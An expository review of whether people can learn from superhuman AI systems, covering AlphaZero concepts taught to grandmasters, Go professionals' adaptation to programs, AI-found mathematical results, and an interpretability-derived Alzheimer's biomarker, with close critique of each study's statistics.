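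In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269, against 7,857 for the human games, so they varied in about 5% more directions. In layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The team concentrated on these two layers. More varied positions don't seem to be the cause, since the raw inputs had a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games (728) than for the human games (730). But rank counts a direction whether or not it matters to the result of a game, and the directions in AlphaZero's games may not include all those in the human games.

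The team tested each candidate vector by measuring how well directions from each set of games could reproduce it. Suppose there are only two activations, the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8), and the candidate concept is (0, 1). The closest multiple of the human direction is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0.48, 0.64), with a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.64, and a positive score means that the direction from AlphaZero's games reproduces the concept better. The team repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a vector only if the score was positive every time.

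This removed a further 27.1%. Out of every 1,000 vectors, 24 passed the first filter and about 17 passed both.

### The lesson

The four grandmasters ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts without help. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

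Analysis of AlphaZero's internals determined how the puzzles were grouped, but the lessons consisted of moves. The grandmasters never saw a vector or an activation, and nobody named or described the concepts for them. Chess coaches teach in much the same way when they set a batch of puzzles on one theme.

All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
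| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

On one of the eight concepts, a grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, following the usual principles. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 first. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. It is now on the square the grandmaster picked, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the standard count. White has no quick win and goes on developing pieces. White still stands better because Black's pawn is on h6,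 a weakness without which the same sacrifice would lose.

Another puzzle for the same concept also begins with a quiet move, by the queen. It prepares for White to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king, which again goes against the usual advice. The grandmaster called this pawn move "not natural" but thought the queen move was useful. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting small weaknesses to place the pieces better for the long term. They acknowledge that people know the separate elements, but they think the combination is new.

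For the five concepts on which scores did not rise, the researchers suggest that the later puzzles may have been harder, some concepts may be difficult to teach, or a player may have overthought a position. The results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A player might have failed to learn a concept because it is beyond even a grandmaster, or because four examples were too few.

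### Did the concepts cause the improvement?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of the chance error in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Thirteen whole-number changes that average 0.85, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be hard to explain by luck if the 13 results were independent. But they come from only four people. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse.

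A score for a single concept is very weak evidence of learning. For the concept that went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, the grandmaster might have been able to solve exactly two of the eight puzzles from the start and learned nothing. The team assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, so both solvable puzzles would land in the last phase 21% of the time. Over 13 concepts these chance effects should mostly cancel out, so they probably don't account for the whole improvement.

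The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players had practiced on a dozen or more difficult puzzles and had seen AlphaZero's answers. They could have learned that the obvious move was usually wrong and started looking for stranger ones, without picking up any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas and so should be less susceptible to it than weaker players. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect.

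As in the test with the student networks, the team could have added a comparison group, in this case grandmasters who studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves chosen without the vectors. If that group had improved just as much, then looking inside the network would have added nothing to showing people its best moves. This is a real possibility, because Go players have improved by studying a program's moves alone. The team instead spread the grandmasters' limited and very expensive time over many concepts, because they couldn't tell beforehand which ones people could learn. They call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

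### Is AlphaZero's move the right answer?

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so a higher score could mean better chess or closer imitation of AlphaZero. Imitating AlphaZero often improves a player's chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster. But when several moves are about equally good, a player could score higher without playing better.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and found that the networks preferred different moves in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Before any search, two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favored a pawn move. A player who had studied one of these networks would score poorly when graded against another,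 without having played any worse.

Dropping pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued about equally reduces this problem, though the values still come from AlphaZero. A separate engine could instead score the answers by calculating how much worse each chosen move is than the best one. This would show whether a grandmaster had learned to find better moves or only to choose the moves AlphaZero prefers.

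### New to whom?

The novelty filter has a similar weakness, because the team passed the human games through AlphaZero's network before comparing them. The comparison cannot detect a human idea for which the network has no direction. The human data also includes only moves that grandmasters played in the sampled games. The filter could therefore count an idea as new if grandmasters understand it but avoid it, perhaps because it is risky against a human opponent, or if it is familiar but appears in positions that human openings rarely lead to.

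Schut and colleagues chose this measure because any new chess idea will involve known elements such as sacrifices and weak pawns, so a description would make it sound familiar. The grandmasters' reactions are some independent evidence of novelty. They described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" and one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The team's definition of superhuman knowledge also includes new ways of reasoning with existing ideas, and the queen sacrifice is closer to that than to a wholly alien concept.

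### No words for what the players learned

Nobody could state the concepts precisely by the end of the study. In one puzzle, most players would continue attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe this concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also built a graph connecting the new vectors with labeled human concepts. It links the concept behind a queen sacrifice to gaining space and recapturing material, but these links don't define the concept.

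The lack of a description makes the result hard to check but doesn't refute it, since a player who has learned from examples may still play better. If two grandmasters studied the same puzzles, nobody could tell whether they had learned the same idea. Neither of them could write it down for a third player, who would have to study the puzzles too.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested how well language models can explain why an engine prefers one move to another. They gave each model several positions that followed from Stockfish's best move and several that followed from a weaker one. The model had to propose a motif, a yes-or-no property of the board that holds in the first group and not in the second. They then tested the motif on positions the model had not seen, including near misses, in which the player begins with the right move but later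 throws away the advantage. They scored each motif by its accuracy on the type of position it handled worst.

When asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%. Many of the motifs described incidental features of the particular board. One checked whether the two queens stood on certain squares, which was also true in all the near misses. Each model then built up a collection of motifs by testing its proposals on 200,000 positions, and selected from that collection when explaining a move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the best of eight models. Choosing the best available motif from all eight models, with the answers known, would have scored 66%, so part of the difficulty is knowing which motif applies.

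Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the improved ones in 60% of 232 judgments. The margin of error runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. The most common motifs were a lead in material and having both bishops, which every club player knows. Press and Golubev point out that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's reasoning, and they never looked inside the engine. The method describes a superhuman player's moves in human vocabulary, whereas Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that this vocabulary might not cover.

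### Other chess networks

If a concept is real knowledge about chess, it should still apply in unfamiliar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using six human concepts and a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They found concept vectors from labeled positions in ordinary chess, with a sparse method much like the one used on AlphaZero. They then tested the vectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row, so memorized openings are useless. Experts labeled 240 Chess960 positions for the test, 40 for each concept.

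On Chess960 positions, the vectors' accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for a knight outpost (a strong advanced square for a knight), but only from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the center. Across all six concepts and three kinds of probe, the losses ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points, mostly less than the 10–20% in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding. That is a strong conclusion to draw from drops of this size, when all the sparse vectors still did much better than guessing. Some of the loss could also come from fitting the vectors to ordinary positions. Fitting them to Chess960 positions gave mixed results, but there were too few examples per concept to tell whether this explains the loss.

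The network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, so its concepts unsurprisingly hold up less well there. AlphaZero's concepts might hold up better or worse. The study tested only concepts that people already have, and the grandmasters' puzzles came from ordinary chess, so nobody knows whether the ideas the grandmasters learned are general principles or depend on types of position that AlphaZero often reaches.

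Lomasov and colleagues also found that probes detect human concepts less accurately in the deeper layers, much as McGrath and colleagues had found in AlphaZero. Accuracy was typically 70–85% in the early layers and 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The deeper layers may contain concepts people lack, but the drop would fit equally well if they were turning familiar concepts into a choice of move, in a form that simple probes cannot read.

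The nearest thing to a replication uses Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) keeps the comparison between good and worse lines but replaces the optimization with a sparse autoencoder. One part of the autoencoder's dictionary is for features that the two lines share, and the other is for features that differ. If the differing features capture the reasons for a plan, a classifier should be able to use them to tell good lines from worse ones. The classifier scored 0.566 with the differing features and 0.537 with the shared ones, where guessing gives about 0.5.

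Some features that Poupart picked by hand seemed to respond to pieces being protected and to threats by a rook, both of which beginners learn. Poupart didn't test whether any feature was new to people, and no players took part. The study shows that others can apply the general approach to an open engine, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the result with the grandmasters.

Repeating the human study exactly would require AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, and the grandmasters' individual answers are private. However, Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles from the study. Another team could give them to new players, add the control group the original lacked, and have an independent engine mark the answers.

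## What people learn from superhuman systems without looking inside

The grandmaster study had no control group, but professional Go players provide a rough one. They have trained with superhuman programs for years without needing anyone to examine a network's activations. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has passed 3,900 Elo, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With that gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Anything players have learned from such programs came from the programs' outputs, so interpretability has to add to what people can learn from outputs alone.

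### Go before and after the programs

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 1.3 million moves that Korean Go professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, choose its own move and estimate the player's chance of winning after either one. On average, the estimated chance was 3.52 percentage points higher after the program's move.

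The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It narrowed clearly only after October 2017, when the release of Leela Zero gave players a program they could run themselves. AlphaGo had shown players only its moves, while Leela Zero also displayed the alternatives it had evaluated, a win probability for each, and the predicted continuation. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning process and not from its actions alone. But what they call reasoning is still output, because the display doesn't include the network's activations.

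Besides showing players the reasoning, the release let them try any position as often as they liked, instead of studying whatever games AlphaGo had played. The essayist Karlsson doubts that seeing the reasoning explains the improvement, and the records are not enough to separate the effect of seeing it from that of extra practice and feedback.

The evidence that the programs caused the improvement is stronger. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players had little access to the programs. The gap stayed roughly flat for players in service while it narrowed for the others. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), checked whether service itself might explain this difference. Players who served before the programs existed chose moves about as well during service as they had before it.

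*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarizes a separate study that measured the effect in Go. Players' decisions improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program's release, and by two points within two years. That is a lot if the usual gap is around 3.5 points, though the two studies used different data.

### Memorized or understood?

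In the Korean data, nearly all the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, when similar positions recur from game to game. There was no visible gain over the next 90 moves. Someone who had absorbed a general principle should be able to use it later in the game too, although later positions are also more varied and harder to study. Players learned from Leela Zero, which also scored their moves, so a player who copied its move from memory got a perfect score.

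Corner openings show in more detail what Go players adopted from AI. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves played in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular pattern of the AI period had been almost unknown before, but soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. By a standard measure of concentration, variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally common patterns to the equivalent of 20.

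Some of these ideas were new to people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, on how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the traditional corner patterns during training and then dropped some in favor of its own, which professionals now study.

The strongest players changed their play the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their choices, only the best players can work out why a pattern is good and how to follow it up. But the best players may also have memorized more. Distinguishing these explanations would require positions that resemble the studied ones but call for a different move, and game records rarely provide them in a controlled way.

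In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader change in style. They treat the board as a network that links groups of stones and contested areas. To measure a link, they repeatedly add a stone at random and use the program KataGo to estimate how far control of the two places shifts together. "Strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many places depend on each other. For example, if every link has a strength of 0.5, two linked places have a tension of 0.5, and three places all linked to each other have a tension of 1.

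Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. The team attributes the rise to AI, including early programs such as Crazy Stone. But Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone at only about 2,000 Elo, when the best human had almost 4,000, so professionals can't have had much to learn from it. Something else probably started the rise and may have contributed to the later increase.

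Random moves produce more tension than professionals do for most of the game, and beginners produce even more, so high tension isn't in itself a sign of skill. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get better, so a general improvement in skill is unlikely to explain its rise among professionals. Human error rates still climb as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the engines' error rates stay low. Professionals seem to accept complicated positions more often than they used to, but the evidence that they have learned to handle them is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

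### Chess, and a chain of learners

Bilalić and colleagues found no comparable jump in chess when they compared 11.6 million decisions from elite games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The best players improved gradually over the decades, with no visible extra gain when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player, but his moves were no more accurate than in the early 2010s.

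Older engines had outclassed the best chess players since the mid-2000s, so players may have had less left to learn from the new ones. The study also excludes the first ten moves of every game, because players at this level know them as established theory. In Go, people improved in the opening, so the chess study could have missed a similar gain.

A useful answer can also get lost as people pass it on. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) had 177 people plan eight-step routes through small networks, where each step gained or lost points. Participants played in chains, and each first saw the previous player's route. People tend to avoid a route that begins with a large loss, even if it pays off later. In half of the chains, an algorithm with the opposite tendency played second.

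On networks where the human tendency lowers scores, the first person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person scored about 13 more, which could be chance, and after that there was no benefit. People copied the algorithm's routes less than equally good human routes, although they didn't know which routes came from the algorithm. The algorithm was only about as good as a person, and each participant saw a network once, so the result may not apply to professionals who consult a program every day, such as the Go players who kept the new corner patterns.

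### Putting a program's choices into words

An idea might be easier to pass on if someone could state it. Press and Golubev try to state a system's ideas without looking inside it, using the motifs described earlier and a method called BinProp. A motif's score reflects how well it generalizes to new positions.

The eight language models averaged 7.9% when the team asked for motifs directly and 23.5% with BinProp. BinProp also worked in Go, where it raised Fable 5's score from 15.9% to 31.4%. Higher scores seem to reflect better knowledge of the game. When the team built simple chess position evaluators from ten motifs each, those with higher-scoring motifs agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Nobody has tested whether people who read the motifs play better.

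One of their comparisons uses an earlier system that probes Leela Chess Zero's activations for 21 human concepts, then has a language model write commentary based on the five most relevant. With Fable 5 as the writer, this system scored 5.1%, hardly better than the 3.1% Fable 5 scored without the probes. The comparison isn't quite even, because another step had to turn the commentary into code before scoring. Still, testing proposals against 200,000 positions helped far more than probing for familiar concepts. These probes can't find unfamiliar concepts, so the result doesn't show whether those would help more.

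### A counterexample, and then an explanation

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer completely without knowing where it came from. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps built from polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

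On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. It is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that a person can verify this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated July 20. People can therefore know that the conjecture is false without knowing how the model worked internally.

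The check did not show why such a map exists. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted two days after the announcement, notes that the map is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by a brute-force search. By July 23 there was a geometric explanation: the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) credits this explanation to Speyer.

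A simpler map shows why tangent lines are useful here. Take the parabola y = x², go to the point (t, t²), and move along the tangent there by s times the direction (1, 2t). This gives the map

$$(t, s) \mapsto (t+s,\ t^2+2ts)$$

Two tangents to the parabola pass through (0, −1), so the map sends both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to that point and can't be undone. It isn't a counterexample, because its determinant is −2s, which varies and is zero on the parabola. The three-variable map keeps the overlapping tangents while making the determinant constant, which is the hard part.

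Once people had the explanation, they could derive results that weren't in the original answer. Gao constructed counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send as many points as desired to a typical point. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* adapted the original map to refute a related conjecture. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, showed that very elementary mathematics is enough to find one.

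This is much better evidence of understanding than a Go player's improved opening, though people had some help from AI in reaching that understanding. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), an early geometric interpretation also came from AI, and Fable 5 helped Gao with proofs.

How Fable 5 found the map is still unclear. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, couldn't tell from the announcement and set out to find a route without AI. Such a route shows how someone could have found a counterexample, but Fable 5 may have taken a different one. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which products of variables appear in the map's formula, but not why they have the coefficients they do.

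### A saving of one percent

The second case concerns two standard problems in computer science. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The known methods took roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ for a network of n points. Researchers had assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

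*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. The practical value is negligible, so people gained little beyond the knowledge that the assumption was false and an argument they can work on.

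People have made use of the model's proof. Strengthening a proof requires a good grasp of how it works, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month. Apart from the original result, that paper cites work from 1981 to 2024, including early results on fast matrix multiplication. The model may therefore have found a new way to combine existing ideas, rather than a concept that no person could have had.

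A finished proof leaves out the approaches that failed and whatever made the successful one seem worth trying. A mathematician hoping to solve the next problem might value that judgment more than the proof. They could ask the model for it, but, as with Claude's account of addition, the answer may not describe what the model did.

### When the stronger player is wrong

Superhuman programs also make mistakes that people can exploit. TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows* reports that an amateur beat a top-ranked Go program using a strategy developed with the help of another program that searches for such weaknesses. So a program can win almost every ordinary game and still badly misjudge certain kinds of position.

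Anyone who extracted the program's judgment of those positions, from either its win rates or its activations, would learn something false. This could even appear as progress in the studies of Go players, because they rely on programs to grade moves and assess positions. A faithful explanation might reveal that the judgment rests on a poor shortcut, but only to someone who already had reason to question it. In Go, an opponent can provide that reason by beating the program, but a diagnostic model has no opponent looking for its weaknesses.

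### Where outputs run out

Go players and mathematicians didn't need to look inside the network because they could check its answers in other ways. An overseer who cannot check a model's report that a program contains no sabotage gains little by asking the model again. Evidence from the model's internals that it had detected something suspicious would be new information, if the method for reading those internals had proved reliable on cases with known answers.

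Interpretability could also help with knowledge that a model uses but doesn't output. A Go program's win rate reduces its analysis of a position to one number, and professionals had to guess at the reasons behind the new corner patterns. None of these Go and chess studies tested whether findings from the activations would have helped players learn more. Medical models often give people even less to learn from, because a risk score doesn't come with anything like the sequence of moves that a player can study.

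## Discoveries drawn from the insides of scientific models

In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported that it had found a new sign of Alzheimer's disease by looking inside a medical model. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes its study of Pleiades, a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Pleiades belongs to Prima Mente, an AI company that studies brain disease. The proposed sign is the length of the fragments, which researchers can measure without the model. The first tests are encouraging but very small.

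### A model that reads DNA fragments

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short fragments called cell-free DNA. In a living cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. When the cell dies, the DNA breaks mostly between the spools, according to a research poster (Heuer, 2024). The DNA around one spool is 147 base pairs (letters of DNA) long, or 167 with the piece that links it to the next spool. Fragment lengths therefore partly reflect how the dead cell had packed its DNA. Many fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active and that differ between cell types.

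Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025), in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens, each of which stands for a DNA letter or a methyl group. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines the activations from individual DNA fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one prediction for the patient. The classifier learned from the blood samples of 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The samples contained over 30 billion fragments.

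Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* gives the model's AUROC as 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen patient has an 82% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would give 50%. The trade publication GEN reports a "success rate" of 89%, rising to 97% when the model is combined with protein measurements, but does not define the term.

No doctor could diagnose Alzheimer's by reading millions of DNA fragments, so Pleiades is superhuman in that narrow sense, but doctors have other blood tests. According to the Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026), the FDA cleared the first in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026. The first measures the ratio of two proteins associated with the disease. Goodfire describes Pleiades only as comparable to the leading protein tests. The reason to look inside Pleiades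 was to find a different sign of the disease. When the model came out, Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127* reported that Pleiades's developers acknowledged they could not yet tell which biological mechanisms its predictions depended on.

### From activations to fragment length

Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This showed what information was available to the classifier, but not which information it used.

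The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. This method is based on how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and a common version multiplies that rate by the feature's strength. Nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

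These methods are mechanistic because they work on the model's internal features, but they don't give a full explanation. Gradient attribution predicts the effect of a change without making it. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a customer story about the same project, mentions that the researchers also removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no results from this. A strong correlation with length also doesn't prove that a feature represents length. The feature could represent something that usually accompanies short fragments, such as a particular kind of cell death.

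The team also examined how Pleiades represents fragments of different lengths. Reduced to three dimensions, the activations lie along a U-shaped curve, with short fragments at one end and long ones at the other. Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bends and concluded that the model treats certain lengths specially, including the familiar 167. However, its account describes 167 as a point where the curve bends least in one passage and lists it among the peaks in curvature in another. The geometry is therefore weak evidence about the disease, but it did suggest size ranges to try in the next step.

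### A formula with eleven ingredients

The team built a much simpler classifier to test the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length, including the average, the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome whose methylation differs between four relevant cell types. This gave 2,478 candidate features, about 30 for every person in the training data, so some were bound to separate patients from healthy people by chance.

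To guard against differences between laboratories, the team replaced each person's measurements with ranks. Suppose the median lengths in three regions are 160, 170 and 165, which rank 1, 3 and 2. If a laboratory's procedure makes every fragment five base pairs shorter, the medians change but the ranks do not. The team also drew 100 new training sets at random from the 81 people, with some people appearing more than once in a set and others not at all. They kept a candidate only if the selection procedure chose it in at least 90 of the 100 sets. They then combined the eleven remaining candidates into a diagnosis using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Measures of unusually short fragments were overrepresented among the eleven.

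The test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, the team put methylation and cell type (an estimate of which kinds of cell the fragments came from) through the same selection procedure.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
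| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and a score of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of the pairs correctly. That is probably better than guessing, since the interval stays above 0.5. The advantage over methylation is less certain. The gap of 0.23 is about 1.4 standard errors, judging by the widths of the intervals and treating the two scores as independent, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Since the scores come from the same 25 people, a proper comparison would match the results person by person, but the sample is too small to settle much either way.

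Goodfire also used its own versions of the earlier biomarkers in this comparison. One study it cites, *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection* (Pollard, Saito and colleagues, 2025), built a new methylation atlas of six types of nerve and support cell and trained its classifiers on that atlas. A fair comparison would run those classifiers on the same blood samples.

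The combined formula's 0.84 is not directly comparable to the full model's 0.82, because the formula was scored on the 25 people, while the preprint scored the full model on the 81-person cohort. Even equal scores on the same people would not show that the formula captures everything Pleiades has learned or works the same way, because two equally accurate tests can misdiagnose different patients. Comparing the formula's and the model's answers patient by patient would be more informative.

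The team also ran the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (0.51). They take this as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's specifically rather than brain damage in general. It could also mean the classifier fails on data collected in a different way. Including Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would have distinguished these explanations.

### Was it new?

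Goodfire writes that cancer researchers had used fragment patterns for years but that nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. The broad idea was already in print. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, cites a 2020 report that found similar amounts of cell-free DNA in the blood of patients and healthy people, but different fragmentation patterns. The review suggests using this difference for diagnosis. Heuer had found shorter fragments in two groups of patients with ALS, another disease that destroys nerve cells.

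A far larger study, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, describes fragment patterns in 1,446 people and reports using them to detect Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645. Its summary does not mention Pleiades or any other foundation model. The study supports the claim that fragments carry a signal of Alzheimer's, but it also suggests that researchers could have found that signal without examining the inside of a neural network. The new part of the Goodfire study may be the particular combination of regions and lengths.

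Goodfire emphasizes interpretability's contribution to "hypothesis triage", meaning help in deciding what to test first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible signals and limited laboratory time, so a good ranking would be valuable. But once someone had thought of fragment length, they could compare it with methylation using an ordinary statistical procedure, without access to the model. Measuring what interpretability added would require comparing how many hypotheses two teams test before finding a good one, one with access to the model's internals and the other with only the scientific literature.

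### Could it be a laboratory artifact?

Fragment length is unusually sensitive to how blood samples are handled. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven kits for extracting DNA from blood and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples, probably because blood cells had burst in the archived samples and released longer DNA. *The ctDNA Paradigm*, a 2026 review, warns that damaged red blood cells or careless separation of the plasma can also alter fragmentation patterns.

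If a clinic handled its patients' blood differently from that of healthy volunteers, a classifier could learn that difference and appear to detect the disease. Ranking removes a shift only if it affects every region equally. The test on a second cohort helps because an accident of handling in one study should not recur in another, though it could if both studies recruited patients in clinics and healthy people elsewhere. Age could also confound the results, since the study of 1,446 people found that fragment sizes change with age. The 81 people in the training group were well matched for age and sex, and any later group would need to be matched too.

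*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* measured a median DNA fragment length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 healthy people, a difference well within chance. This rules out the simplest reading of the Goodfire result, that people with Alzheimer's have noticeably shorter DNA in their blood. It does not refute the result itself, which depends on the relative lengths in eleven combinations of region and measure. Fragments could be shorter in a few regions and longer in others without changing the overall median.

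Goodfire concedes that its methods can show which features drive a prediction, but not whether those features reflect the disease or how the data were collected. *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, its marketing page for companies that train biological models, is bolder, calling the study the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Prima Mente is a paying customer of Goodfire, and both companies gain if the signal proves real, so confirmation by an outside group matters more than usual.

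### Clinical validation

According to Goodfire's customer story, the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and a publication will follow. Prima Mente has its own laboratory for testing hypotheses that its models generate.

The clinical study SANDBOX is enrolling 1,000 patients with suspected dementia in the UK. Prima Mente sponsors the study and Imperial College London leads it, according to MediWales. GEN reports that it has 15 sites. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page lists a start date of September 2026 and describes the Edinburgh site as still in setup.

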